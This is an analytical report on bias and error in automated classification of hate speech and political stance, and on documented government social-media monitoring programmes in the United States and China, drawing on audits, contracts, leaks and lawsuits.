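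Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the data. They were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets, so the problem wasn't limited to one group of labellers.

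The bias has persisted in software that people still use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a popular open model that scores how toxic a text is. On average, it scored texts in African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity as texts in Standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". Ghimire argues that the choice of threshold, the score above which a system flags a post, does more harm than the biased scores themselves, because a threshold that looks neutral turns the difference in scores into a difference in treatment.

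LLMs make serious errors on this task too. In Kotte's audit, Mistral labelled 60.4% of the harmless tweets as hate speech and Qwen 53.3%. Zephyr labelled 43% of all the tweets as hateful, which matched the true share only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly marked 23.9% of the harmless ones, so nearly a third of the tweets it marked as hateful were harmless.

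Performance also depends on whom the hateful post attacks. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models ranked hateful posts above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people, but only 0.58 for posts about Black people and 0.57 for posts about women. Because these groups are the subjects of the posts rather than the writers, the scores show that a moderation system can fail to protect a group. The dialect studies show a different harm, in which a system can wrongly flag what members of a group write.

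### Party labels, politicians' names and the model's own politics

A fair stance classifier should give the same label to the same argument whoever makes it. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested this by repeating an experiment that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had run on people. They used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Each statement appeared either with no party named or as the position of the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. Two OpenAI models and two Llama models then labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration.

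Naming the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive, and naming the Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to label it negative. The ten human coders in the original experiment showed a similar bias, but only for those two parties, while the models' labels also shifted when centrist parties were named. Vallejo Vera and Driggers applied the same statistical method to the models and the human coders, and estimated that the Green label raised the chance of a positive judgement by 46 points for the models and 22 points for the coders.

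Knowing the writer's party can help a reader interpret a vague statement such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." But the party label can mislead when someone departs from the party line. A classifier that relies on it might miss a governing party member's guarded criticism of the Assembly Act but flag the same words from an opposition member.

Changing the name of the person under discussion has a similar effect on sentiment labels. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences adapted from European news and chosen to make sense with any name. Seven models labelled each sentence in six languages as positive, negative or neutral towards the politician, producing nearly 25 million labels. Because only the name changed, a consistent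 model would have given each sentence the same label for every politician.

The politician named in a sentence affected how every model labelled it. The models labelled sentences naming politicians of the left or centre more favourably, and those naming politicians of the right or far right more negatively. The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Larger models were generally more biased than smaller ones from the same family, so more capable software won't necessarily solve this problem.

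If the effect carries over from news sentences to stance in social media posts, a right-wing government would wrongly flag more posts, because the software would classify neutral remarks about its leaders as hostile. A left-wing government would miss more of its real critics. Elbouanani and colleagues didn't test this, and sentiment is often a poor guide to stance.

Research on stance detection suggests that errors are uneven across targets. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found relatively large biases when the target was Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton or the legalisation of abortion. A post's emotional tone, positive or negative, also skewed the labels.

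The left-wing lean of LLMs may explain little of these results. Many studies have found that LLMs tend to give left-wing and libertarian answers to political questionnaires. Debevc and colleagues tested whether this affects classification by telling models to adopt political roles. One Gemma model normally scored −2.73 on an economic scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Its score moved to −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of free markets, but its labelling of hate speech changed only modestly. The size of the model and the group under attack had larger effects on the labels.

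That experiment suggests that a model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how it will classify posts, although it didn't test stance labels, and a role given in the instructions isn't the same as a leaning acquired in training. Vallejo Vera and Driggers offer a simpler explanation for their own results, which is that models learn from their training texts which positions usually go with which parties, and so use a party's name as a clue, much as people do.

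A model's apparent leaning also depends on the country and the language. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu et al., 2026) tested how nine models responded to 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. Most tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh et al., 2026) found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to side with the country whose language the user wrote in. These results show that "left-leaning" is too simple a description to predict errors outside Western party politics. However, both studies tested what models support, so they don't show that models mislabel what other people support.

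### Whether human reviewers catch the mistakes

Human review does not always catch errors, though institutions often answer worries about them by pointing out that a person checks every flag. On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself smiling beside a bulldozer, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement.

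*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that the man's colloquial Arabic phrase for "good morning to you all" differs from "hurt them" by one letter. His post included a photo of a bulldozer, which officers took as further evidence of a planned attack because attackers had used bulldozers before. They discovered the mistake only while questioning him, and then released him. Police confirmed the mistaken arrest. Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post beforehand, but police would neither confirm nor deny that account, according to *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (The Express Tribune, 2017).

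The software in this case translated the post rather than classifying it, but the case shows how human review can fail. The officers looked at the post before they acted, but they couldn't read the Arabic, so they relied on the translation and saw an innocent photo as incriminating. An Arabic speaker could have quickly cleared the man by reading the post.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's incorrect output despite evidence against it. The arrest looks like an error of commission. One case doesn't show how often officials make such errors, but it does show that having a person in the process isn't enough to prevent them.

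Reviewers see only the posts that the software flags, so they can clear someone who was wrongly flagged but won't notice when it misses critics who write in a particular style. The institution will then get a distorted picture of who opposes it.

Reviewers also have biases. Party labels swayed the human coders in the Austrian experiment, and a reviewer's screen may well show a person's party, religion or past posts next to the flag. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a later study by Sap and colleagues in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. If a classifier flags too many posts in African American English, a reviewer with those beliefs would be less likely to remove the false flags.

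The result was more encouraging in the earlier study by Sap and colleagues, where labellers made fewer biased judgements once they knew a tweet's likely dialect. This suggests that reviewers can do better when they have relevant knowledge and a reason to doubt the flag. The useful questions about a review process are therefore whether the reviewers know the language and the local politics, how much time they have, and what happens to them if they dismiss a flag that turns out to be right.

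When the base rate is low, even good reviewers can leave more false flags than true ones on a list. If reviewers of the government's original list dismiss 90% of the false flags and mistakenly dismiss 10% of the true ones, the list will still contain 72,000 opponents of the Act and 99,000 people who don't oppose it.

Time also limits human review. If 180 analysts each worked 1,700 hours a year, they could review 1.07 million flags in a year by spending about 17 minutes on each. If the system produced that many flags every week, and each analyst worked 35 hours a week, they would have about 21 seconds per flag. Continuous scanning can therefore reduce a serious review to a formality, even if no one decides to abolish it.

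### Choosing whom to watch

An institution can discriminate with a classifier that is equally accurate for everyone, and an audit of the classifier's error rates would not reveal it. Suppose two ethnic groups have a million people each, 5% of each group opposes the Act, and the government watches everyone in the first group but only a tenth of the second. Using the original classifier, it would wrongly flag 95,000 people in the first group and 9,500 in the second. It would also find ten times as many real opponents in the first group, so its records would make that group look more rebellious and seem to justify watching it more closely.

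A US plan to screen foreign visitors combined this problem with doubts about whether the software could work. In 2017, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked companies for a system that would automatically search social media and the rest of the internet to determine whether a visitor might commit a crime or a terrorist act, or was a "positively contributing member of society", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Techdirt's *ICE Drops Extreme Vetting Software Plan* (2018). *The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, told companies it hoped to avoid legal problems by targeting only non-citizens and collecting only public information.

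In November 2017, more than 50 computing experts wrote to oppose the plan. Sharma reports that they doubted an algorithm could make such judgements accurately or ethically, since people write inconsistently on social media and often post misleading things. Their case was strong. Researchers can test a stance classifier because people can usually agree on what a post says about a law, but they have no similar way to check a prediction that someone will contribute positively to society. The system would have learned from officials who confirmed or corrected its decisions, so at best it would have reproduced their opinions about who deserved a visa.

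The software would also have flagged many people wrongly because very few people plan serious attacks. ICE expected it to flag at least 10,000 people a year for investigation, according to Privacy International's *US Immigration and Customs Enforcement abandons machine learning to identify terrorists*. Even if 100 of them had been planning a serious attack, an extraordinarily high number, 99% of the flags would have been wrong.

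A coalition of 55 civil rights and other organisations sent DHS a separate letter that month, which Human Rights Watch (2017) published. The coalition warned that the surveillance could lead visa holders and applicants, and the people they communicate with, to censor themselves online. Those contacts would include US citizens, so surveillance limited to foreigners could also affect citizens' speech.

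ICE dropped the machine-learning requirement in May 2018, saying it had found no "out-of-the-box" software that could do the job well enough. It didn't respond directly to the experts' objections. ICE already had reason for doubt because, according to Sharma, the DHS inspector general had found in February 2017 that four of the department's pilot projects were poor at finding damaging information or useful leads, or even at matching social media accounts to the right applicants.

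ICE continued the screening after dropping the software. It hired the defence company General Dynamics under a $113 million contract that included 180 analysts to examine people's social media by hand. This removed the errors of an automated score but didn't change the choice of whom to watch. Officially, ICE dropped the software because of how it judged the products available in 2018, so the decision gave people no lasting protection against better ones.

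### When the classifier is right

If the government in the first example had a perfect classifier, it would flag all 100,000 opponents of the Assembly Act and nobody else, with equal accuracy for every dialect, language and party. If it also watched the whole population, it wouldn't single out any group for monitoring. But if it then denied jobs or passports to the people on the list, it would still be discriminating against them for a lawful opinion. The classifier's accuracy would make this viewpoint discrimination possible.

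An audit of errors can't detect the harm to people who are correctly flagged as dissidents. A good result could even help the government defend the system as fair. The harm depends on what the government is looking for and what it does to the people it finds. The same objection would apply if officials had compiled the list by hand.

Some remedies for bias therefore help both research and surveillance. Elbouanani and colleagues found that replacing politicians' names with invented ones made sentiment labels more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. That would help a researcher who wants to measure opinion fairly and a ministry that wants fewer false flags on its list of critics.

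Other remedies require more surveillance. In the experiment by Sucu and colleagues, the profiles that improved accuracy recorded each writer's apparent political side, usual subjects and tone, and whom the writer supported or criticised. An operator using this method to avoid misreading innocent people would first have to compile a political file on each of them.

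## Records of monitoring systems in the United States

American agencies produce many records when they buy software. Contracts give prices and purposes, privacy assessments describe how an agency plans to use a tool, and lawsuits sometimes force the release of user guides and emails. These records are good evidence of what an agency bought or asked for, but weaker evidence of what its staff then did. Brochures contain only vendors' claims about their products, and court complaints contain unproven allegations.

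Most of the detailed records concern DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE. They include plans to collect and count lawful criticism, but no public record described here shows officials using a stance classifier to choose whom to investigate. Where the records show how officials chose people, the officials used keywords, names they already had, or lists made by others.

### Giant Oak and "derogatory" posts

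When ICE dropped its plan for automated vetting in 2018, it was already paying the company Giant Oak for Giant Oak Search Technology (GOST), a tool that ranked what it found about people online. DHS had used GOST since 2014. DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2023), a form approved by its privacy officials in 2019 and later made public, describes how investigators used the tool.

ICE investigators used GOST to search for people who already had a file. An investigator uploaded 30 to 50 facts about each person, such as a name, phone number and course of study. GOST then searched the web, commercial databases and social media for the person's accounts, photographs, addresses and associates. The investigator checked whether the results were about the right person and saved anything useful. ICE mainly wanted to locate people who had overstayed their visas, but it also looked for evidence of crimes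 or security threats, and for students who had switched to subjects with military uses. The targets were foreigners, although a search could also collect information about associates who were US citizens.

404 Media's *Inside ICE's Database for Finding 'Derogatory' Online Speech* describes a user guide and other files that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained through a lawsuit. The database, GOST, ranked results from 0 to 100 by relevance to the user's mission. Analysts could give images a thumbs up or thumbs down and review an applicant's "potentially derogatory social media".

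404 Media takes this to mean posts that are derogatory to the United States, which would make GOST a tool for finding dissent, but the phrase is ambiguous. In visa vetting, derogatory information is anything that counts against an applicant, and 404 Media uses it in that sense when describing a related system that recommended refusing people entry. Evidence of fraud would qualify, and an angry post about American foreign policy might too, depending on the official. ICE could therefore have used GOST against critics, but 404 Media's account of the files doesn't establish how often its staff counted criticism as derogatory, or whether anyone lost a visa over it.

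When an investigator saved a result, GOST used that choice to rank results in later searches. Investigators who kept saving political posts could have led it to rank such posts higher, even if nobody intended to build a stance classifier. There is no public evidence that this happened.

There is better evidence that ICE watched some nationalities more closely than others. A 2016 pilot targeted people from "countries of concern" who might overstay their visas, and ICE worked with Giant Oak on how the software handled Arabic names. Julie Mao of Just Futures Law, which obtained some of the records, told 404 Media that the records raised concerns about discrimination against Arab communities. Better handling of Arabic names could also have helped ICE avoid confusing people with one another, but it wouldn't have changed which countries the pilot targeted.

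ICE paid Giant Oak more than $10 million from 2017 onwards. A contract between the company and DHS ended in August 2022.

### Tangles and sentiment scores

ICE has since bought Tangles, a tool that scores opinions, or at least their tone. It gathers posts from social media and the rest of the web, and was made by Cobwebs Technologies, an Israeli company that merged with the American firm Penlink in 2023. In September 2025, ICE bought a year's licences from Penlink for $2.28 million without competitive bidding, according to HigherGov's *Purchase Order 70CMSD25P00000138* (2025), an entry in a database of federal contracts. The stated purpose was to gather information for criminal investigations. ScheerPost's *DHS Is Buying Access to Real-Time Location Data* (2026) reports that DHS began another contract with Penlink in April 2026, worth $2.9 million and potentially $8.3 million.

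*Uncovering Webloc* (2026), a study by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, uses leaked manuals and procurement records to describe the monitoring system Tangles. Users search for a keyword, name, email address or username. They can then map a person's contacts, compile a "target card" and receive alerts about new activity. The sources include Facebook, X, TikTok, Reddit and Telegram, as well as the dating app Tinder and the payment service Venmo. The Webloc add-on tracks phones using data from apps and advertising, so users can learn where someone sleeps and works as well as what they post.

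Cox and Malo (2026), in *Penlink named as one of the tech companies*, report from material obtained by 404 Media that Tangles users can run sentiment analysis on a target's posts and add accounts to a watch list. Penlink has also advertised the sentiment feature, according to *Third-Party Vendors of Social Media Monitoring Tools for Law Enforcement Agencies*, a list by the Brennan Center, a legal think tank at New York University. Tangles can therefore almost certainly score tone, but no public record shows ICE using the scores to make decisions. Because the feature analyzes a target's posts, the user has normally chosen the person before running it.

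Customs and Border Protection, another part of DHS, has bought similar software from Fivecast. The software can detect "sentiment and emotion" in posts, according to documents that 404 Media obtained. The agency said it was looking for travellers who might threaten public safety, national security, or lawful trade and travel, but sentiment and emotion would not reliably identify them.

The evidence that officials have used Tangles on protesters is stronger. Unicorn Riot's *Cobwebs Spy Software Locks Onto Protesters* reports that DHS signed a contract with Cobwebs in August 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. An internal DHS report cited by Citizen Lab found that the department used Tangles to compile dossiers on protesters.

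Cobwebs also used political examples to train its customers. A 2020 training manual, which Poulson published in *Israeli firm taught U.S. police how to "target" BLM, Antifa*, lists as targets a Black Lives Matter account in Washington, the hashtag #DefundDCPolice and an anonymous journalist who covered the protests. A 2022 manual focuses on a Dallas estate agent who attended the protest of 6 January 2021 but reportedly never entered the Capitol. The manual ends with a notice that the company had found no conclusive evidence of crime and that readers should presume everyone in it innocent.

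*Using OSINT in Times of Social Unrest*, a marketing document from Cobwebs, starts with search terms such as #Stopthesteal and "election fraud", and its search for "Washington protest" returns 247 results. These were teaching examples, so they don't prove that any police force investigated the people in them, but they do show how the company expected users to begin. A search like this collects posts from everyone who uses the words, including people who post #Stopthesteal to mock it. An analyst would have to separate supporters from opponents by reading the posts or by running a stance classifier, which the document doesn't mention.

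Penlink told 404 Media that its tools use only public or commercially available data and that they help advance criminal investigations and save lives.

### How ICE counts its critics

Within ICE, the Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) has come closest to measuring dissent. It investigates misconduct by the agency's employees and also helps protect them. OPR began with keyword searches. According to the 2019 privacy form, it gave GOST words that might imply violence towards ICE and the names of leaders and staff it thought were under threat. It received a daily report with a screenshot of each matching post and the name of the account. The search would have caught people who criticised an ICE leader by name, but OPR staff then read the posts, decided which were credible threats and passed those to investigators.

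ICE later asked for much more. In early 2025, it invited companies to bid for a new monitoring contract. The Intercept found that the request was nearly identical to one from 2020, which had led to a $5.5 million contract with the defence company Barbaricum. ICE's statement of objectives lists Vine and StumbleUpon among the sites the contractor must cover, although both had closed by 2018.

The contractor had to monitor social media in real time, analyse whether sentiment was positive, neutral or negative, and report every day, even when there was nothing to report. The daily statistics had to include the "total number of negative references to ICE". Threats against leaders, employees and buildings each had a separate count, so ICE was asking for figures on criticism as well as threats.

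A negative reference to ICE is close to a stance against ICE, but the document doesn't specify how the contractor should recognise one. The contractor could search for insults near the agency's name, buy sentiment software, give the posts to an LLM or have people read them. The choice would matter a lot, because a post's tone is a poor guide to its stance.

The same contractor had to identify people as well as count criticism, although an agency can count criticism without collecting names, as a pollster does. Once the contractor found a threat, it had to look for the poster's full name, date of birth, address, Social Security number, employer, vehicle registration and criminal record. If it couldn't identify the poster, it had to supply clues such as a photograph, a likely university and possible family members. It also had to produce psychological profiles and recover deleted messages.

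ICE tied these files to threats, which supports its claim that the purpose is to protect staff. But it described the warning signs broadly, including "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". The contractor also had to look for information suggesting a disruption of ICE's operations, which a peaceful protest outside a detention centre could cause. The contractor was limited to publicly accessible material and could not interact with the people it watched.

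The final version of the request dates from May 2025, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026). In the request, ICE names nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky, and asks the contractor to track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months. Sixteen companies bid. In September 2025, ICE chose Amivero, a small firm in Virginia, for an order worth up to $8.19 million over three years. Contract data list an average of 15 full-time staff.

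ICE gave a narrower account in a privacy assessment approved in August 2025. YAC News reports that, according to the assessment, every tool used by OPR and ICE's criminal investigators searches for keywords related to threats. Both documents could be accurate if keywords select the posts and software or people then rate how negative those posts are. No public record shows whether Amivero uses a classifier for the ratings, or whether a negative rating has ever been enough to start a file on someone.

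### Opting out by not posting

The privacy assessment drew wide attention only in December 2026, after an investigation by the Christian Science Monitor and the University of California, Berkeley. ICE doesn't notify people when it collects their posts. YAC News reports that, according to the assessment, people can avoid collection only if they stop posting or restrict who can see their posts.

This statement is factual and would apply to almost any programme that collects public posts. It also means the only protection ICE offers is a form of self-censorship. Someone who follows the advice and makes an account private can still complain about ICE to friends, but no longer to the public. The assessment doesn't show that anyone has followed the advice.

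*ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that the monitoring by the two ICE units has prompted a lawsuit on free speech grounds. Other suits from 2026 concern what officials do after they notice a critic. In one, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, challenges subpoenas that DHS used to identify social media users. According to the Military.com article *Lawsuit* (2026), EFF alleges that DHS subpoenaed Google within hours of a private citizen emailing an ICE lawyer, and that federal agents then came to the person's home. Another suit accuses the government of compiling secret dossiers on people who observe, document or criticise its actions. Common Dreams reports that the dossiers allegedly include their photographs, number plates and social media accounts.

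In the email case, the critic had written to ICE directly, so ICE didn't need software to find the critic. In another case, Maxwell (2026), in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*, reports that two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator in New York, in June 2026 at a polling site where she was working. They gave her a written warning about a post that named the agent who had fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to delete it. She refused. DHS later alleged that she had published the agent's home address, which she denies. She has reportedly not been charged, and has requested the evidence behind the warning. The reports don't establish whether a contractor, a keyword alert or a complaint led the agents to her.

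DHS says that any allegation that it is trying to suppress free speech is "categorically FALSE", and that the subpoenas came from investigations into threats and the publication of officers' personal details. It cites an 8,000% increase in death threats since Donald Trump returned to office, but declined to give journalists the annual number of threats. An 8,000% increase could mean a rise from one threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100, so the percentage alone doesn't show how many threats there were.

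Looking for threats against officers is legitimate, but critics object to how much else ICE collects. Wilkins (2026), in *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*, calls the stated purpose a pretext for watching critics. According to YAC News, Lauren Regan, a lawyer who has represented several people investigated over their posts, said their comments were rude but nowhere near true threats. Her cases are a selective sample because she defends such people. But the daily count of negative references is harder to explain as a way of protecting officers, because most people who dislike ICE will never threaten anyone.

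### Zignal Labs and a round-the-clock team

Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reports that ICE bought software from Zignal Labs through the reseller Carahsoft under a five-year, $5.7 million contract. Zignal advertises that its software analyses more than 8 billion posts a day. That figure covers the whole product, so ICE may not examine that many, and no public record shows what ICE staff have told the software to look for.

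Zignal's other customers include the Secret Service and the Department of Defense, and the national weather agency has used its software to analyse weather events, according to The Verge's *ICE Is Building a Social Media Panopticon*. The same software can find posts about a flood or a protest, depending on what the customer asks for.

ICE also explored hiring a team to watch social media around the clock. NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists* summarises contracting records that the magazine Wired obtained. ICE wanted 12 contractors in Vermont and 16 in California to find leads for deportation raids, possibly from May 2026. At the time, it was still asking companies whether they were interested, so the records show only a plan.

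The contractors would have compiled files on people for ICE's field offices, sometimes within 30 minutes in urgent cases, according to Kiowa County Press' *How ICE’s plan to monitor social media 24/7 threatens privacy*. The files would have gone into a case management system built by the data company Palantir. ICE said it would focus on people with links to existing cases or potential threats, but the article argues that the search would reach much further in practice.

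The two purchases were separate, but together they show that people could do little of the selection. If 28 analysts each read a post every ten seconds for eight hours, they would read about 81,000 posts a day, or 0.001% of the number Zignal says it processes. Software would have to discard the rest. Whoever chose the search terms or categories would therefore have more influence over which people ICE noticed than the analysts who read the results.

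### "Catch and Revoke"

Of these systems, the State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme is the closest to an announced search for a political position. In March 2025, Axios reported that the department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and would cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Officials presented this as a question of visa eligibility. Civil liberties groups feared that the department would treat ordinary criticism of Israel as support for terrorism.

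Software that did this would effectively be a stance classifier. It would also face the problems described earlier, because it would have to distinguish between defending Palestinians, opposing the war, quoting Hamas and supporting Hamas. The public has seen no accuracy test, list of categories or example of a student whom the software selected.

The best evidence of how officials chose people comes from a July 2025 trial in Boston, in a case brought by associations of university teachers and scholars. Peter Hatch, a senior ICE intelligence official, testified that analysts had looked into about 5,000 people connected with pro-Palestinian protests. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hating Israel, Jews or the United States. The analysts sent the State Department between 100 and 200 reports.

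That doesn't rule out the use of AI elsewhere in the programme. It does show that an institution can go after a viewpoint on a large scale without a classifier, if somebody else has already made a list. (The judge later ruled that the policy of targeting noncitizens for such speech was unconstitutional.)

In a separate case, labour unions are challenging the monitoring itself. In an amended complaint from May 2026 (EFF, 2026), they allege that the government runs a viewpoint-based surveillance programme that covers thousands of their members. They also describe members who have gone silent online (see the section on surveys and interviews).

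The government has widened the group of people whose posts it reads. According to ILRC, an organisation that trains immigration lawyers, the State Department announced in June 2025 that it would review the online presence of all applicants for student and exchange visas. In December it extended the checks to people seeking visas for specialised jobs. That month, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for green cards and citizenship, announced a special vetting unit. Officials can review everyone in a category without software to pick out suspects, although software may determine which posts they see.

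### Protesters on the right and left

Agencies have monitored people with very different politics, sometimes with the same products. In April 2021, Yahoo News published a bulletin from the Postal Inspection Service, the police force of the US Postal Service. Analysts in its Internet Covert Operations Program had followed posts about protests planned for 20 March, including posts from right-wing accounts on Parler and Telegram, and shared their findings with other agencies. The analysts wrote that they had no intelligence suggesting the threats in the posts were genuine.

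Yahoo News later reported that the Postal Service programme used software from Zignal Labs to run keyword searches for upcoming protests, four years before ICE bought the company's product. Republicans in Congress demanded an explanation. The Postal Service's inspector general concluded in 2022 that some of the searches had exceeded its legal authority because the keywords had no connection to the mail.

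The journalist Sam Biddle reported in 2025 that Los Angeles police had received alerts about pro-Palestinian demonstrations against the war in Gaza from Dataminr, a company that scans social media for breaking news. Police emails show that the alerts covered dozens of protests, including some that had not yet begun. Dataminr had already attracted criticism in 2020, when its software monitored the George Floyd protests. According to Poulson, the company called its work "alerting" instead of surveillance and banned police from searching for the word "protest".

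The company's distinction has some basis, because software that detects events can help police find out where a crowd will gather without labeling anyone's opinion. But a march usually has a cause, so a list of people who promote ceasefire marches also identifies supporters of a ceasefire. The ban on searching for "protest" offers little protection if the system sends alerts about protests unprompted. The emails don't show that the Los Angeles police compiled such a list.

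Universities have bought monitoring software too. Social Sentinel, sold as a way to prevent suicides and shootings, scanned public posts for language that suggested harm and sent alerts to campus officials. The Dallas Morning News, working with the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2022 that at least 37 colleges had used it since 2015. Some campus police had used it to follow protests, including at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where students were campaigning for the removal of a Confederate statue. The software classified posts by apparent danger, and campus police turned it towards dissent by choosing what else to watch. Students who had heard only about suicide prevention would not have known that its purpose had changed.

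### Official findings on usefulness

Officials usually justify monitoring by saying that it will help them find threats, fraud or ineligible applicants. The few public official reviews give little support to this claim for the screening of immigrants and visitors. In an early example, the DHS inspector general criticised four pilot projects in 2017. In April 2021, the White House budget office rejected a DHS proposal to collect social media usernames from travellers and immigrants, as the Brennan Center (2025) notes in a submission to the government. The budget office found that DHS had not adequately shown that the information would be useful.

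The State Department began collecting social media usernames from nearly all visa applicants in 2019. The New York Times reported in 2023 that, according to internal documents, intelligence officials had concluded that the usernames added no value to screening applicants for links to terrorism.

DHS nevertheless revived its own proposal in 2025 to collect social media usernames from more than three million people a year who apply for immigration benefits. It said it needed the usernames to verify identities and assess threats. The Brennan Center (2025) replied in October that the department still hadn't justified the collection. In February 2026, the government approved a rule that allows USCIS to collect usernames for one year, according to ILRC.

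These reviews assessed only whether social media helps officials spot dangerous or dishonest applicants, who are hard to find because they are few and have reason to hide. Critics of a government are more numerous and often post under their own names, so a system that is useless against terrorists could still find many critics. No agency has published the figures needed to judge how well its system finds either group, such as the number of people flagged, the share of flags that reviewers dismissed, and how many of the rest had made a threat and how many had only complained.

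## Records of monitoring systems in China and other countries

Chinese government bodies buy reports on public opinion through tenders that anyone can read. The industry that supplies these reports is called *yuqing*, roughly "public sentiment". Much of what outsiders know about the industry comes from the tenders and from leaked files. Since 2025, OpenAI has also described ChatGPT users who seemed to be planning monitoring systems for Chinese officials.

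Like the American records, these sources contain more information about intentions and purchases than about results. They seldom include an accuracy test or the number of people identified, and none of those described here shows that a classifier led to a particular arrest.

### Who buys opinion monitoring in China

*Message Control* (2020), by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg of the magazine ChinaFile, examines about 3,100 procurement notices and related documents that Chinese government bodies had issued since 2007. The buyers included propaganda departments and police forces. Typically, a contractor collects posts about the buyer's region or area of work, rates them as positive, negative or neutral, reports regularly on which stories are spreading, and sends immediate alerts about anything urgent. The notices are easy to authenticate because the agencies publish them, but they don't prove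 that a contractor delivered a working system.

The Washington Post examined similar documents in 2021 and found that Chinese agencies were also buying software to collect posts from Western platforms. Police in Beijing ordered a $216,000 programme to analyse Western discussion of Hong Kong and Taiwan. A state media organisation paid $320,000 for software that searched Twitter and Facebook to build a database of foreign journalists and academics. Building this database required identifying individuals, whereas a summary of opinion could fulfil the police order.

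Officials can use these reports to anticipate trouble as well as to punish critics. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (2017), Qin, Strömberg and Wu studied 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013. They found millions of posts about protests, which helped predict where particular protests would happen. A local official with that warning could settle a wage dispute, send police to a square or detain the organisers. The warning works only if people keep complaining online, so a government that relies on it has some reason not to frighten people into silence.

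Leaked files show the daily work of monitoring in more detail. In 2020, The New York Times and ProPublica reported on more than 3,200 directives and 1,800 memos and other files from the Hangzhou offices of China's internet regulator. The leak also contained files and code from Urun, a company whose software helped local governments monitor online discussion and manage paid commenters. A hacker group supplied the material to the two newsrooms, which independently verified many of the documents. The website China Digital Times had obtained some of them separately.

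In 2024, someone posted internal files from I-Soon, a hacking contractor that worked for Chinese police. Two employees confirmed the leak to the Associated Press. I-Soon offered tools to identify users of foreign platforms such as X.

Police rarely need such tools for posts on Chinese platforms. The authorities have required real-name registration for internet services since at least 2012, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest annual report from Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy. An earlier Freedom House report, *Social Media Surveillance* (Shahbaz and Funk, 2019), describes an unsecured database that a security researcher found online. It held the profiles, messages and shared files of about 364 million Chinese users and was updated daily so that police could track people manually. The database is strong evidence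 of mass collection, but not of automated judgements about anyone's opinions.

Some Chinese software simply looks for keywords. In *Censorship Chokepoints*, Zhang and Sastry (2025) describe how the video app YY checks chats against three keyword blacklists. When it finds a match, the app sends the text and the user IDs of the sender and recipient to a server. A keyword match can't show whether the sender is a critic or a loyalist quoting one, and the recipient may have expressed no view.

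### What ChatGPT users asked for

OpenAI doesn't allow access to ChatGPT from China, but people there can reach it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. The company can read what these users type, but it usually can't see what they do with the answers. It competes with Chinese AI companies and presents its reports as a defence of "democratic AI", so its interpretations deserve some caution, though it is fairly open about which claims it couldn't verify.

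In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of accounts that wrote in Chinese and were active during Chinese office hours. According to its report *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), the users asked ChatGPT for sales pitches for a product called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. The product would collect posts from platforms including X, Facebook and Telegram, and look for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies, and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

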